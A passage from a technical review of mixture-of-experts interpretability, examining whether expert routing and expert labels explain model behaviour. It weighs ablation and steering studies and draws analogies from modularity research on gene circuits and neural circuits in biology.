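They also tested whether routing statistics predict which experts a model needs. In five layers of each of three models, they took 200 token positions and ranked the active experts by one of four statistics, such as how often the router selects an expert or how large its output usually is. They then compared the increase in loss from removing the highest-ranked expert with the increase from removing the lowest-ranked one. None of the 60 combinations of statistic and layer showed a reliable difference. Ranking experts by their routing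 weight on the token itself worked only in the last layer of OLMoE, where the average difference was just 0.23 standard deviations. This exception might occur because no later layers can modify the expert's contribution, but the other two models showed no such effect in their last layers.

*What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) reports a related test on concepts such as religion and clock time. Removing one expert associated with a concept, at one layer, did not reliably harm predictions about that concept more than removing a matched expert did. The test had little room to detect harm for clock time, because the model already gave 99.98% of its probability to the right kind of token. Other experts may have acted as backups for the removed expert, or the removed expert may never have mattered. Researchers could distinguish these explanations by removing suspected backups at the same time.

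### How separate two parts must be before they specialize

Experts are much harder to test than networks whose parts have known jobs and a known number of connections. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built such a network from two recurrent sub-networks of 100 neurons each, which feed their activity back into themselves over several time steps. Each sub-network receives its own image of a handwritten digit. The network must return the first digit if both are even or both are odd, and the second digit otherwise. Each sub-network could therefore specialize in its own digit and send the other a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

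Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the two halves. With $N$ neurons in each half, there are $2N^2$ connections inside the halves and $2N^2p$ between them, so the share inside is $1/(1+p)$. Random wiring would put half of all connections inside. The modularity score $Q$ is the difference:

$$Q = \frac{1}{1+p} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1-p}{2(1+p)}$$

| Fraction of possible connections, $p$ | Connections in each direction | $Q$ |
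|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 |
| 0.18 | 1,800 | 0.35 |
| 0.11 | 1,100 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.49 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 0.50 |

They measured specialization in three ways. The first squeezes each half's output through five neurons and retrains only the final connections to recognize one of the digits. The second searches for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognize a digit, and counts how many lie in each half. The third measures how similar a half's activity stays when one digit is fixed and the other changes. Each measure gives a value for a half's own digit, $M_{\text{own}}$, and one for the other digit, $M_{\text{other}}$. Specialization is then

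$$\frac{M_{\text{own}} - M_{\text{other}}}{M_{\text{own}} + M_{\text{other}}}$$

A half that scores 0.9 on its own digit and 0.3 on the other has a specialization of 0.5.

The first and third measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, near its maximum of 0.5. At that point, fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves are present. The measure based on weights rose earlier, but not substantially until $Q$ was about 0.4. The rooms in Simon's nearly decomposable building scored 0.43, and a network with that score could have little specialization by two of the three measures.

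Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the work with halves of various sizes and looked for conditions that favor specialization. Instead of using a measure based on weights, they removed a half and measured the damage, and again found only weak specialization at $Q$ values above 0.4. When both halves received both digits, specialization fell substantially and depended mainly on size, because the halves divided the work only when each was too small to recognize both digits alone. Specialization also fell when the two digits were often the same, since knowing one then revealed a lot about the other.

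Specialization also changed from one time step to the next. With steady images and many connections, it collapsed as soon as the halves began to communicate. With noisy images, it kept falling, presumably because each exchange brought new information. A label that fit one half early in the computation would therefore be wrong later.

*Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* reports a similar result for recurrent networks whose neurons were divided in advance into two groups. The task had two independent memory channels, but neurons responded to a mixture of both unless training also minimized the mutual information between the groups.

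### From small networks to transformers

These experiments are only loosely related to experts. An expert's weights connect its neurons to the residual stream, not to one another. If we treat the stream as one group and each of 128 experts as another, every connection runs between groups, and $Q$ is about −0.25. This score barely reflects expert boundaries, because they limit when connections are active rather than which connections exist.

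Two of Béna and Goodman's findings still seem relevant. All experts in a layer receive the same input, which was less favorable to specialization in the small network. But a single expert is far too small to do the whole layer's work, a condition that restored some specialization there.

The small network also lacks a router, so both halves run on every input. An MoE model trains each expert only on the tokens it receives, which can make experts differ regardless of how sparse their connections are. Béna and Goodman suggest that specialization may have appeared only at extreme sparsity because their task requires a single bit. Their results refute the general claim that separate structure guarantees separate function, but they can't show how specialized the experts in a language model are.

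Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, offer an explanation of why structure and function come apart. Information travels along paths of several connections, so direct connections can be a poor guide to influence. If $W$ is a network's table of weights, each entry of $W^k$ multiplies the weights along every path of $k$ steps between two units and adds up the results. The researchers combine paths of different lengths:

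$$R = \sum_{k=2}^{L+1} (\alpha W^*)^k$$

$W^*$ is a rescaled version of $W$, $L$ is the number of time steps, and $\alpha$ (set to 0.8) makes longer paths count for less. Suppose unit A reaches unit B by two paths, one with weights 1 and 0.5 and the other with weights 1 and −0.5. The products cancel, so A has no net influence on B despite the connections. Two units with no direct connection can also influence each other strongly through a third.

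Sharma and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to combine signals from four groups of inputs. They compared the best possible pattern of influence with both the paths from inputs to outputs and the direct weights between hidden units.

| Task | Correlation for paths | Correlation for direct weights |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging within groups | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Subtraction between groups | 0.99 | 0.19 |
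| Addition across groups | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| Multiplication across groups | 0.92 | 0.03 |

The comparison favors paths because inputs and outputs have a fixed order and hidden units don't, which has little to do with the paths' length. Shuffling the hidden units along with their connections wouldn't change what the network does, but the direct weights would match the expected pattern less well, even if the hidden units formed perfect modules. A fairer test would first sort the hidden units into the groups that fit best.

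The researchers conclude that structural modules become functional ones only if the paths respect the boundaries between them. That is plausible, but they have not yet tested it on networks with different degrees of structural modularity, and they leave transformers and MoE models for future work. On their account, expert boundaries should constrain function only weakly, because any expert can reach any later one in two steps through the residual stream. But a path may carry no influence; for example, an expert that reads only directions an earlier expert never writes to is unaffected by it, at least before normalization. The sum over paths also treats the network as linear, so it would miss the interaction in the ReLU example, where both experts' paths to the later unit are the same whether or not the experts reach its threshold.

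### The same experts in every subject

Experts may share more than their inputs and later layers. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue that a small "standing committee" of routed experts handles much of the computation whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. For each domain, they listed the experts with the highest average routing weights, keeping as many as the model selects per token.

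The lists for different domains overlapped by about 87% on average in all three models. Two lists of eight that differ by one expert have an overlap of 78%, so most pairs differed by one expert or none. The committees, the groups of experts that rank consistently high across domains, had two to five members in the layers that the researchers highlight. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four experts received 70.5% of the total routing weight, even though that model also has two shared experts.

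This concentration is hard to reconcile with load balancing, which pushes the model during training to spread work evenly across its experts. In one OLMoE layer, three of 64 experts received 44% of the weight. A likely explanation is that Wang, Xu and colleagues normally recorded routing only at the last token of each question, although they also report supplementary results on ordinary web text. If every question ends with the same instruction or symbol, we should expect similar routing there, and the experts involved might simply prepare the model to answer. Averaging routing over every token of the exam questions would help to separate the effect of the last token from a general preference for the same experts.

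The committee's membership also depends on how many experts the model may use. Reducing OLMoE's active experts per layer from eight to six left only 39% of the original members in the new committees. With 12 or 16 active experts, fewer than 30% remained.

To test whether the committee matters, they suppressed its members in one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite at a time.

| Layer where they suppressed the committee | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
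|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 58% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 52% | 36% |
| 10 | 9% | 55% | 36% |
| 26 | 3% | 59% | 38% |

The damage is severe, but the researchers acknowledge that they made no comparison with other experts that receive as much routing weight. In layer 26, only about 5% of the model's answers were correct, far fewer than guessing would produce. The model may therefore have lost the ability to answer in the right form, not just the knowledge the questions require.

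*Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025), which uses game theory to attribute a network's performance to its parts, provides similar evidence for a single expert. One expert in an early layer contributed strongly in every domain, and removing it reduced accuracy about as much as removing the 70 least important experts together.

If such experts are common, they are evidence against the idea that experts divide the work by subject. But some may have a single function that is needed in every subject, since Wang, Xu and colleagues found that words such as "which" and "the" repeatedly activated the same committee members across domains.

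### Contributions that stay the same across contexts

Even when experts share inputs and a residual stream, a short label can still explain what an expert does if the expert makes the same contribution whenever the label applies, whatever else is in the stream. For example, if an expert raises the score of a closing bracket by about 2 in chemistry papers as well as in computer code, we can describe its effect without knowing which other experts ran.

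Artificial transformers show that components can share a residual stream without interacting. Tracr compiles simple algorithms into transformer weights and gives each variable its own directions in the stream, perpendicular to those of the other variables, so that each operation reads only the variables it needs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined 129 such transformers and found essentially no interaction in 99 of them, meaning that the components' effects add. Training does not guarantee this separation in ordinary models.

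To test an expert in a language model, researchers could choose an effect that its label predicts, such as a higher score for a closing bracket. They would run the model on text A, where a bracket is open, and text B, where none is. They would then rerun A with the expert's output from B, and B with its output from A, using zero wherever the router did not select the expert. Suppose the scores for a closing bracket are as follows.

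| Text | Expert's output from | Score if the contribution is stable | Score if it depends on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 5 | 5 |
| A | B | 3 | 3 |
| B | A | 3 | 1 |
| B | B | 1 | 1 |

In the stable case, the expert's output from A raises the score by 2 in either text, and the interaction is 5 − 3 − 3 + 1 = 0. In the other case, it raises the score only in A, and the interaction is 2. This design tests the expert against the rest of the model at once. Testing every pair of experts separately would take much more work, because the 384 experts that run on one token in Qwen3-30B-A3B form 73,536 pairs.

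The choice of texts matters because interactions shrink as texts become more alike. A test that changes one word could make nearly any expert look stable. The texts should differ in subject, author and which other experts run. Researchers should also estimate the expert's contribution on some texts, use that estimate to predict its contribution on others, and compare the errors with those for random groups of neurons of the same size.

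Some interaction is compatible with a good explanation. An expert that closes brackets should have little effect when no bracket is open, and its label can include that condition. Explaining the expert is harder if its effect also varies widely among texts where a bracket is open. Each further condition makes the description longer, and if most of the conditions concern which other experts ran, a person would have to understand those experts too in order to use the label.

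## Whether changing the route changes behavior as an expert's label predicts

Herbst and colleagues gave one expert in layer 4 of OLMoE the label "Patent/Legal citations". If the label describes what the expert does, forcing the model to use the expert should make citations more likely, and blocking the expert where a citation is due should make them less likely.

Routing records can't replace these experiments. Suppose the expert runs on 60% of the tokens in legal documents and 5% of tokens elsewhere. The record would look the same whether the expert supplied case names, formatted section numbers, or added almost nothing. Engmann and colleagues describe the problem using Judea Pearl's distinction between what we can conclude from observing a system and from changing it. They point to two earlier cases in which interpretability researchers relied on observation. Attention weights did not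 predict what happened when researchers altered the inputs that the weights highlighted. Saliency maps, which mark the inputs that seem to matter most, looked much the same after researchers randomized the model's weights.

*What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses separate names for the two kinds of evidence. A "domain expert" is one the router favors for a subject, while a "driver expert" is one whose routing score strongly affects the model's predictions when changed. An expert can be both. To compare the two groups, the researchers multiplied the experts' scores by a factor below 1, such as 0.8, in a task of identifying the emotion in lines of television dialogue. The table gives accuracy, except for Qwen-MoE, where it gives a weighted F1 score.

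| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts weakened | Driver experts weakened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 0.514 | 0.431 | 0.441 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 0.608 | 0.556 | 0.515 |
| Qwen-MoE | 0.613 | 0.542 | 0.503 |

Weakening the driver experts did more damage than weakening the domain experts in two of the three models, but the domain experts clearly mattered too. Routing records can therefore help identify experts that matter, although to know how well, we would need to compare these results with the effect of weakening randomly chosen experts that are equally active. The method multiplies an expert's score by 0.8, which raises a negative score, so it weakens an expert only when its score is positive.

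Adding to a score is more predictable. To force expert $i$, researchers add a constant $b$ to its score:

$$\tilde{s}_i = s_i + b$$

Researchers can block an expert by lowering its score until another expert takes its place. At the first layer they change, every expert still receives the same hidden state as before, so any difference in the layer's output comes from which experts run and how much weight they have. But almost any large change to routing could disturb the model. Forcing a random expert in the same way shows how much disturbance to expect, and forcing an expert with similar activity or output size shows whether those properties explain the result.

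### Forcing a colon onto another path

In *What MoE Routing Controls*, Mukund Athmaram, Manoj Rao and Liang Ma apply this method to expert paths, which Ye and colleagues had proposed as explanatory units. They choose tokens that express a concept or share a role, record the top-ranked expert for each token at every layer, and take the most common one as that layer's target. As the model generates text, they add a constant to each target's score. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, their main model, the router still chooses the other seven experts.

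In their first test, the researchers used the colon, which follows different paths in Python type annotations and in clock times. They gave the model code that ended in a type-annotation colon and forced that colon onto the clock-time path in layers 8 to 39.

| Path | Share of digits in the output |
|---|---|
| The model's own | 0.087 |
| Clock-time | 0.792 |
| Random | 0.018 |

The digit share was nine times as high as without steering and 44 times as high as with a random path. The second ratio is larger because the random path itself suppressed digits. The researchers also steered colons from each of three uses to each of the other two. In all six cases, tokens typical of the new use became more likely than with a random path, by a factor of 2 to 40.

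The choice of path therefore changes what the model writes, but the clock-time label describes the change poorly. One continuation was "188108824081", a string of digits rather than a time. A score based on digits can't distinguish a path for clock times from a path for numbers in general.

### Topics change probabilities more than text

Religion gives a stricter test because the researchers built the path from Chinese words and measured its effect on English ones. The two sets share no tokens, so the effect couldn't come from the model repeating the words that defined the path. The researchers steered layers 16 to 31 on 60 neutral English prompts, such as "Let me tell you about". English religion words became 7.1 times as likely as with a random path, and words on a second list, kept separate, became 12.4 times as likely. The path also had a larger effect on the first list than any of 30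 other random paths.

Yet the generated text barely changed. A path for money made money words 3.6 times as probable as a random path did, but these words still made up only about 1% of the output, no more than with the random path.

Athmaram and colleagues suggest that once the model has written one digit, another becomes more likely, whereas a religious word may not make another religious word more likely. To test this, they steered only some of the 12 tokens the model generated after the colon.

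| Tokens steered | Share of digits in the output |
|---|---|
| None | 0.085 |
| First only | 0.21 |
| First four | 0.60 |
| All after the fourth | 0.41 |
| All | 0.79 |

Steering the first four tokens had most of the effect of steering all of them, which supports self-reinforcement for digits. The researchers did not show that a lack of self-reinforcement explains the result for topics. A simpler explanation is that steering raised the probability of religion words too little. Even with steering, their total probability was only 0.0083 per token, and at that rate about 85% of sampled 20-token passages would contain none. In a comparable experiment with the clock-time path, the probability of tokens typical of times reached 0.457.

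### Nine topics

When the researchers repeated the test with nine topics, the effect was strong for religion and money and weak for law. They found no reliable effect for medicine, nature, food, travel, emotion or time. They also checked whether each path raised the odds of its own topic's words more than those of other topics' words. The table gives their results as odds relative to a random path.

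| Path | Odds of the path's own words | Odds of religion words |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | × 13 | × 13 |
| Law | × 1.7 | × 2.0 |
| Nature | × 0.67 | × 5.3 |

Someone relying on the label "nature" would have predicted the wrong result, because the path made nature words less likely and religion words much more likely. Several paths seem to affect religion words, so part of the large increase may come from the words themselves rather than from this path.

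Neither how distinctive a topic's words were nor how often they appeared predicted which topics would respond. Each had a correlation of only 0.11 with the size of the effect, though nine topics are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Agreement among a topic's words didn't seem essential either, because money words went to the same expert only 48% of the time. So we can't yet tell in advance which paths will work.

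### The expert or its weight

Adding a constant to an expert's score also raises its share of the layer's output. In the earlier example with scores of 2 and 1, adding 8 to the second score raises that expert's weight from 0.27 to above 0.999. The other expert still runs but contributes almost nothing.

Steering had a similar effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, where it raised the target expert's weight to about 0.96, compared with about 0.42 normally for the top-ranked expert. Adding 6 to the scores was enough to rank the clock-time target first in every steered layer. Adding 8 instead left the top-ranked experts unchanged but raised the probability of tokens typical of times from 0.139 to 0.457.

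To separate the expert's effect from that of its weight, Athmaram and colleagues forced either the religion expert or a random one into the selected set at fixed weights. At a weight of 0.42, the religion expert raised the probability of religion words to 3.45 times its normal level. The uncertainty is large (95% interval 1.44 to 9.82), and the effect on the second word list was not statistically significant. At 0.125, an equal share among eight experts, the effect disappeared. The random expert never raised the probability above its normal level.

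They also compared full steering along the religion path with paths made of experts that the router uses equally often, or whose outputs are equally large. The religion path had 3.7 times the effect of the first kind of path and 6.6 times that of the second. So the choice of expert matters, but a large part of the effect depends on giving that expert an unusual amount of weight.

The method also keeps the input fixed only at the first steered layer. After that, each forced expert receives a hidden state that earlier forced experts have changed. The experiment therefore tests a whole sequence of experts and can't confirm any single expert's label. Steering only the few experts that a topic's Chinese and English words share reached 2 to 4 times the level for a random path, compared with 17 to 28 times for steering the whole middle band of layers.

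### Results differ between models

The researchers repeated the religion test in three other models. They also counted how many of six topics had a path of their own.

| Model | Topics with their own path | Religion words, relative to a random path |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6 of 6 | 7.1 × |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 6 | 3.2 × |
| OLMoE | 6 of 6 | 1.3 × |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 5 of 6 | 0.2 × |

The table doesn't support Athmaram and colleagues' conclusion that steering depends on whether a topic has its own path. OLMoE has a separate path for every topic and shows almost no steering effect, while Qwen1.5-MoE has the fewest separate paths and the second-largest effect. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, religion words were less likely when the model was steered to the religion path than when it was steered to a random one.

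Part of the difference comes from how models weight their experts. Qwen3-30B-A3B rescales the selected experts' weights to sum to one. OLMoE doesn't, so steering raised the selected experts' total weight from about 0.4 to 0.98, and forcing the clock-time path had no effect on the share of digits. Forcing the same path while keeping the total at its normal level raised the share of digits from 0.04 to 0.28, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time.

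### Blocking the experts behind a fact

Forcing the model to use a path can show that the path is enough to produce a behavior, but not that the model normally relies on it. Athmaram and colleagues tested for this reliance only by removing single experts, not whole paths, and the removals did not reliably cause harm specific to a concept.

Bandarkar and colleagues blocked groups of experts on questions such as which species is usually first associated with making stone tools. To compare routing between languages, they averaged each expert's routing weight over the question and answer, then subtracted the expert's average for that language. The subtraction keeps experts that are used for a language in general from being mistaken for experts specific to the fact. For example, if an expert has a weight of 0.03 on the Romanian version of the question and 0.02 on Romanian questions in general,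 its score is 0.01.

For each question, they selected up to 25 experts whose scores were reliably higher in languages where the model answered correctly. After they blocked these experts, GLM-4.5-Air no longer answered 69 of 381 questions correctly in any language. Blocking experts selected for a different question did little harm. This control is stricter than blocking random experts because it matches the type of expert as well as the number.

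The method works only for facts that the model knows in some languages but not in others. Blocking was much less effective when the model had answered correctly in more than 80% of languages, perhaps because it has several ways to retrieve well-known facts. The study also tested the experts in the same languages used to find them. Finding experts in half the languages and blocking them in the other half would show whether the same group retrieves the fact in both halves.

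Bandarkar and colleagues caution that these experts may perform some step in retrieving the fact, such as recognizing that the question is about a species, rather than storing the fact itself. Favoring these experts didn't help the model answer. This is the reverse of the result for the religion path, where forcing the experts had an effect but removing one did not.

Removing larger sets of neurons can have an even greater effect. When Zhou and colleagues removed the neurons that contributed most to computer code, all six of their models solved at most 0.4% of the problems in two programming tests. As with the neuron sets for multiple-choice questions, this shows that the models need these neurons, but not that the neurons have only one function.

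### Experts that write in one direction

In their geometric-routing study, Ternovtsii and Bilak test labels on individual experts. Each of their 8,192 experts reads one direction of the hidden state and writes in one direction. The logit lens shows which words an expert promotes, which for one expert include "London", "Paris" and "Berlin".

Even an expert limited to one direction needn't represent one concept that a person would recognize. The researchers inspected the ten words that each expert promotes most and found a single coherent category for only about 15% of experts. They describe another 65% as moderately polysemantic.

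They then blocked four experts with clear labels. The table shows how the probability of words in each category changed on prompts where such words were likely.

| Expert's label | Change after blocking |
|---|---|
| Time | −33.7% |
| Geography | −23.2% |
| Numbers | 0.0% |
| Connecting words, such as "moreover" | −0.4% |

The last two experts rarely ran on the test prompts, so blocking them removed almost nothing. The same problem weakens the control. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but that expert was probably inactive, since only about 1% of the experts in a layer run on a given token. A better control would be to block another expert that ran on the same prompt.

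Steering tokens towards the expert for time also raised the probability of time words, on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%. However, steering moves a token's position in the space the router uses, which changes the scores of all the experts in the layer.

The cleanest intervention left the router alone and replaced the direction in which the geography expert writes. Geographic words became 46% less likely on relevant prompts and no less likely on others. This is good evidence that the expert affects those words. However, the expert's label came from the same direction that the researchers replaced, so a lower direct contribution to geographic words was expected. The experiment also showed that later layers didn't make up for the loss.

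### How routing can matter little to quality

In a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) report an apparently opposite result. They trained small language models on Wikipedia text with five routing designs. For example, one selects 12 experts at once, while another selects four at a time in three rounds. Over 15 runs, the designs reached nearly the same perplexity.

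| Model | Perplexity (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Standard linear router | 32.76 |
| Five designs based on similarity | 33.93 to 34.72 |
| Dense layer with 12 neurons | 34.49 |
| Random routing, fixed before training | 35.03 |
| Routing by a token's position in the text | 36.04 |
| Trained model with all experts set to zero | 494.5 or 846.9, depending on the design |

The two findings are compatible because experts can adapt to many routing schemes during training, but once training ends, each expert suits the scheme it was trained with. Suppose a layer should output 1 for nouns and −1 for verbs. One model learns to send nouns to expert 1 and verbs to expert 2, and another learns the reverse. Neither model makes errors, so the choice between these two schemes has no effect on quality. But if we send a noun to expert 2 in the first model, the output changes from 1 to −1.

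In a further experiment on the design with three rounds, Ternovtsii and Bilak made every round of a trained model reuse the first round's routing. Perplexity rose from 34.62 to 37.26, even though the expert choices in different rounds were already about 97% the same. This small change to a trained model raised perplexity by more than the entire difference between the five designs.

Perplexity also averages over all text, so an expert that is essential for a few geographic words may hardly affect it. And these models had little to gain from good routing. The dense layer with 12 neurons, which does the same computation per token, performed about as well as the five designs. Setting all experts to zero shows that the model depends on them as a group, but not that dividing the work among 1,024 experts per layer is useful. The result may not hold for large models that gain more from their experts.

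An expert's label also applies only to the trained model it came from. When the researchers matched experts from two training runs by the 20 words each promotes most, the best matches had an average overlap of 0.15, or about 5 shared words. That is about five times what chance would produce, because each expert had 1,024 possible partners and the best of that many random pairs would score about 0.03. The researchers instead compare 0.15 with 0.0003, the overlap expected for one random pair, which makes the ratio about 500. Some functions seem to recur between runs, but in different experts.

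### Control and explanation

Intervening on an expert can reliably change a behavior even if the expert's label doesn't explain how the behavior arises, just as pulling a fuse reliably stops a refrigerator even though the fuse doesn't cool anything. Knowing what an intervention does is enough for control, but an explanation also has to predict when the expert acts during ordinary use and what it contributes.

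*Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?* (2026) reports that in ten models, activating the single expert that ranked highest for mathematics raised scores on a sample of exam questions by 3% to 45%. This could be very useful to a developer, but we can't tell from it whether the expert does arithmetic, recognizes notation or makes the model write longer solutions. Athmaram and colleagues cite Fayyaz and colleagues (2026), who promote or suppress individual experts to control behaviors such as safety and faithfulness.

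Forcing a path can be a reliable way to control the model's output even when the path's label is wrong. Forcing the clock-time path reliably produces digits, but the label "clock time" predicts outputs such as "10:30", which the model rarely writes. Forcing an expert can also have no effect even when its label is right, because the expert may depend on information from earlier layers.

Researchers could test the clock-time path as an explanation by first writing down what its label predicts. They would then block the whole path while the model completes timetables, sports scores, prices and Python types, and compare the damage with that from blocking other equally active paths on the same text. If the model got worse only at timetables, the label would be accurate. If it also failed on scores and prices, "numbers after a colon or decimal point" might be a better label. If nothing changed,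 researchers could still use the path to make the model write digits, but it would not explain how the model normally writes the time.

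## What structural and functional modules in biology show

Biologists have dealt with this problem for much longer than AI researchers have. Organisms have visible parts, from organs down to single genes, but those parts may not be the right units for explaining what the organism does.

We can divide the same system in several ways, which is part of the difficulty. In Simon's building, insulated walls separate the rooms. An electrician would divide the same building into circuits, and one circuit might supply sockets in three rooms. We would use the rooms to explain how the temperature evens out and the circuits to explain which lights go off when a fuse blows. About ten years after Simon's article appeared, the philosopher William Wimsatt discussed it in *Complexity and Organization* (online since 2022), where he argues that different ways of dividing a system can yield boundaries that don't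 coincide.

In "Functional Analysis" (1975), the philosopher Robert Cummins distinguished analyzing a system by its functions from analyzing it by its components. A drip coffee maker, for example, heats the water, moves it to the filter and keeps the pot warm. A single heating element does all three jobs, so a list of the steps would not match a list of the components.

Some biologists have estimated how many functions an organism has by counting its types of parts. According to *Parts as proxies*, nobody has shown that the two numbers are correlated. Many functions could cross the boundaries between parts, as the fight-or-flight response seems to.

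### The same wiring with different functions

Genes can form circuits by switching one another on and off. In *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*, Payne and Wagner (2015) examined every possible three-gene circuit in a simplified model. Each gene is either on or off, and its next state depends on the current states of all three. Three genes have 2³ = 8 joint states, so the rule for one gene gives its next state, on or off, for each of the eight. A circuit has three such rules, or 24 binary choices, which gives 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 circuits.

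The form of a circuit is its wiring diagram, which shows only which genes affect which. There are 104 of these diagrams. Suppose genes A and B both regulate gene C. In one circuit, C turns on only when A and B are both on, and in another, either is enough. The two circuits have the same diagram but behave differently when only one of A and B is on.

Payne and Wagner define a function as a starting state paired with the steady state the circuit reaches from it. There are 64 such pairs. They also count combinations of pairs that one circuit can have, which brings the total to 32,399.

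| Wiring diagram | Functions and combinations it allows |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | 12 |
| Feedforward loop | 64 |
| Median of all 104 diagrams | 994 |
| Every gene regulates every gene | 28,990 |

The diagram is also hard to infer from the function, because 77% of the functions and combinations of functions are possible with more than one diagram. Knowing several functions makes this easier, since a single function is compatible with 89% of the diagrams on average, and a pair with only 42%.

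These counts depend on the definitions. The diagrams don't distinguish switching a gene on from switching it off, and Payne and Wagner note that a more detailed diagram might allow fewer than 12 functions. Counting combinations also gives much larger numbers than counting the 64 basic functions. Jiménez, Cotterell and colleagues point out in *A spectrum of modularity in multi‐functional gene circuits* (2017) that other researchers would say a circuit that sorts many starting states into a few end states has only one function, making a decision.

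Even with stricter definitions, the example of gene C would remain. A routing record has the same limitation as a wiring diagram, because it shows which experts took part but not what they computed. The study doesn't show whether the parts of a circuit have separate functions, because it treats each circuit as a whole.

### Two functions that need the same genes

Jiménez and colleagues did look inside circuits. They simulated a row of 33 cells, each with the same two genes, one of which sends signals to neighboring cells. They looked for two behaviors, lateral induction and lateral inhibition. In induction, a cell's state spreads to its neighbors until the whole row shares it. In inhibition, each cell pushes its neighbors into the opposite state, which produces an alternating pattern.

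The researchers tried all 1,200 possible wiring diagrams, each with 10 million settings for the strengths of the connections and other parameters. Of these diagrams, 258 could produce either behavior. In 72 of these, the researchers could switch between the behaviors just by changing the background activity of one gene, without altering any connection.

Both behaviors depend on both genes in these 72 circuits, so we can't assign a separate gene to each behavior. In some of the circuits, which Jiménez and colleagues call hybrids, we can divide the connections instead. A hybrid contains two simpler circuits, each of which can produce one of the behaviors on its own. In the hybrid they analyzed most closely, each behavior also arose through the same dynamics as in the corresponding simpler circuit.

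Other circuits, which they call emergent, can't be divided in this way. One contains a simple circuit for inhibition, but no part of the whole circuit can produce induction on its own. Induction needs every connection and arises through a different mechanism than in the simple induction circuits. The emergent circuits were as robust as the hybrids, so there is no obvious reason why they wouldn't evolve.

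This matters for the view that explanatory units in an MoE model cross expert boundaries. If the model resembles a hybrid circuit, researchers who stop using experts as their units can hope to find better ones, such as sets of neurons or subspaces. If it resembles an emergent circuit, they may find no separate unit for a function however good their method is. We can't tell from the study which is more common in organisms, because the researchers who ran it deliberately searched for circuits in which the two functions share all their genes.

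### Overlapping modules in a fly embryo

The gap genes, which help lay out the body segments of a fly embryo, are a real example of overlap. Verd, Monk and Jaeger (2019), in *Modularity, criticality, and evolvability of a developmental gene regulatory network*, studied four of them: *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* and *giant*. Each is active in broad bands along the embryo. The edges of the bands nearer the head stay in place, while those nearer the tail move forward over time.

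The four genes are too densely connected to form separate clusters, so Verd and colleagues looked for modules in the network's activity. In a computer model fitted to measured protein levels, they removed one gene at a time and checked at each position whether the activity of the others changed. In each region, one gene could be removed without changing the activity of the others. Positions in the table run from 0% at the head end to 100% at the tail end.

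| Position | Dispensable gene | Remaining module | Edges of the bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35–47% | *knirps* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *giant* | Fixed |
| 49–59% | *giant* | *hunchback*, *Krüppel*, *knirps* | Fixed up to 52%, then moving |
| 61–75% | *hunchback* | *Krüppel*, *knirps*, *giant* | Moving |

*Krüppel* belongs to all three modules, and each of the other genes belongs to two. The modules also have the same wiring diagram, but they behave differently because their connections differ in strength and because they receive different signals from proteins that the mother supplied.

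The modules share parts, but their functions can change separately because one change can affect each module differently. In the scuttle fly *Megaselia abdita*, the moving edges begin at about 40% instead of 52%, and *Krüppel* represses *hunchback* more strongly. When Verd and colleagues strengthened that repression in their model of the middle module, the point where the edges begin to move shifted towards the head. The first module contains the same connection, but its edges stayed fixed unless the researchers also changed other connections.

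The modules do not match the full model everywhere. The third matches it only as far as 63%, perhaps because it also needs a fourth module that lies mostly outside the region studied. Beyond 52%, the middle module produces nearly the same gene activity as the full model but through a different arrangement of steady states, so it predicts what the network does better than it explains how. Another limitation is that the evidence for the modules comes from removing genes in a model, not in embryos.

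In Jiménez and colleagues' hybrids, both functions depend on both genes, so Verd and colleagues are wrong to describe the hybrids as pairs of completely disjoint structural modules. The hybrids support Verd and colleagues' own conclusion that a network can have intelligible modules without having separate parts.

### Neurons that belong to two circuits

A small group of neurons controls the stomach of crabs and related animals, and researchers can identify each neuron by the nerve through which it reaches a particular muscle. *Innexin Expression in Electrically Coupled Motor Circuits* reports 26 to 30 neurons in the group, depending on the species. The neurons produce two rhythms, which move different regions of the stomach. The pyloric rhythm repeats about once a second, and the gastric mill rhythm every 5 to 15 seconds.

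The two rhythms do not have entirely separate sets of neurons. *Coupling between fast and slow oscillator circuits in Cancer borealis is temperature-compensated* (2021) describes two neurons, IC and VD, that fire in time with both.

*Neuropeptide Modulation Enables Biphasic Internetwork Coordination via a Dual-Network Neuron* (2024) reports that another neuron, LPG, switches from taking part in only the pyloric rhythm to taking part in both rhythms when researchers apply a particular neuropeptide, a small signaling molecule. LPG then also helps coordinate the two rhythms. The pyloric rhythm speeds up during LPG's long bursts and slows down while LPG is silent and IC fires. The researchers found that both changes depend on LPG.

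A list that assigned every neuron to one circuit would therefore be wrong about IC and VD, and right about LPG only in some chemical conditions. The two rhythms are still distinct functions, with different speeds and muscles. LPG can also be described briefly, as long as the description includes the condition: "pyloric, and also gastric mill when this neuropeptide is present." An expert whose role depends on the surrounding text would also need a label that states the condition.

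### Structural modules without matching functions

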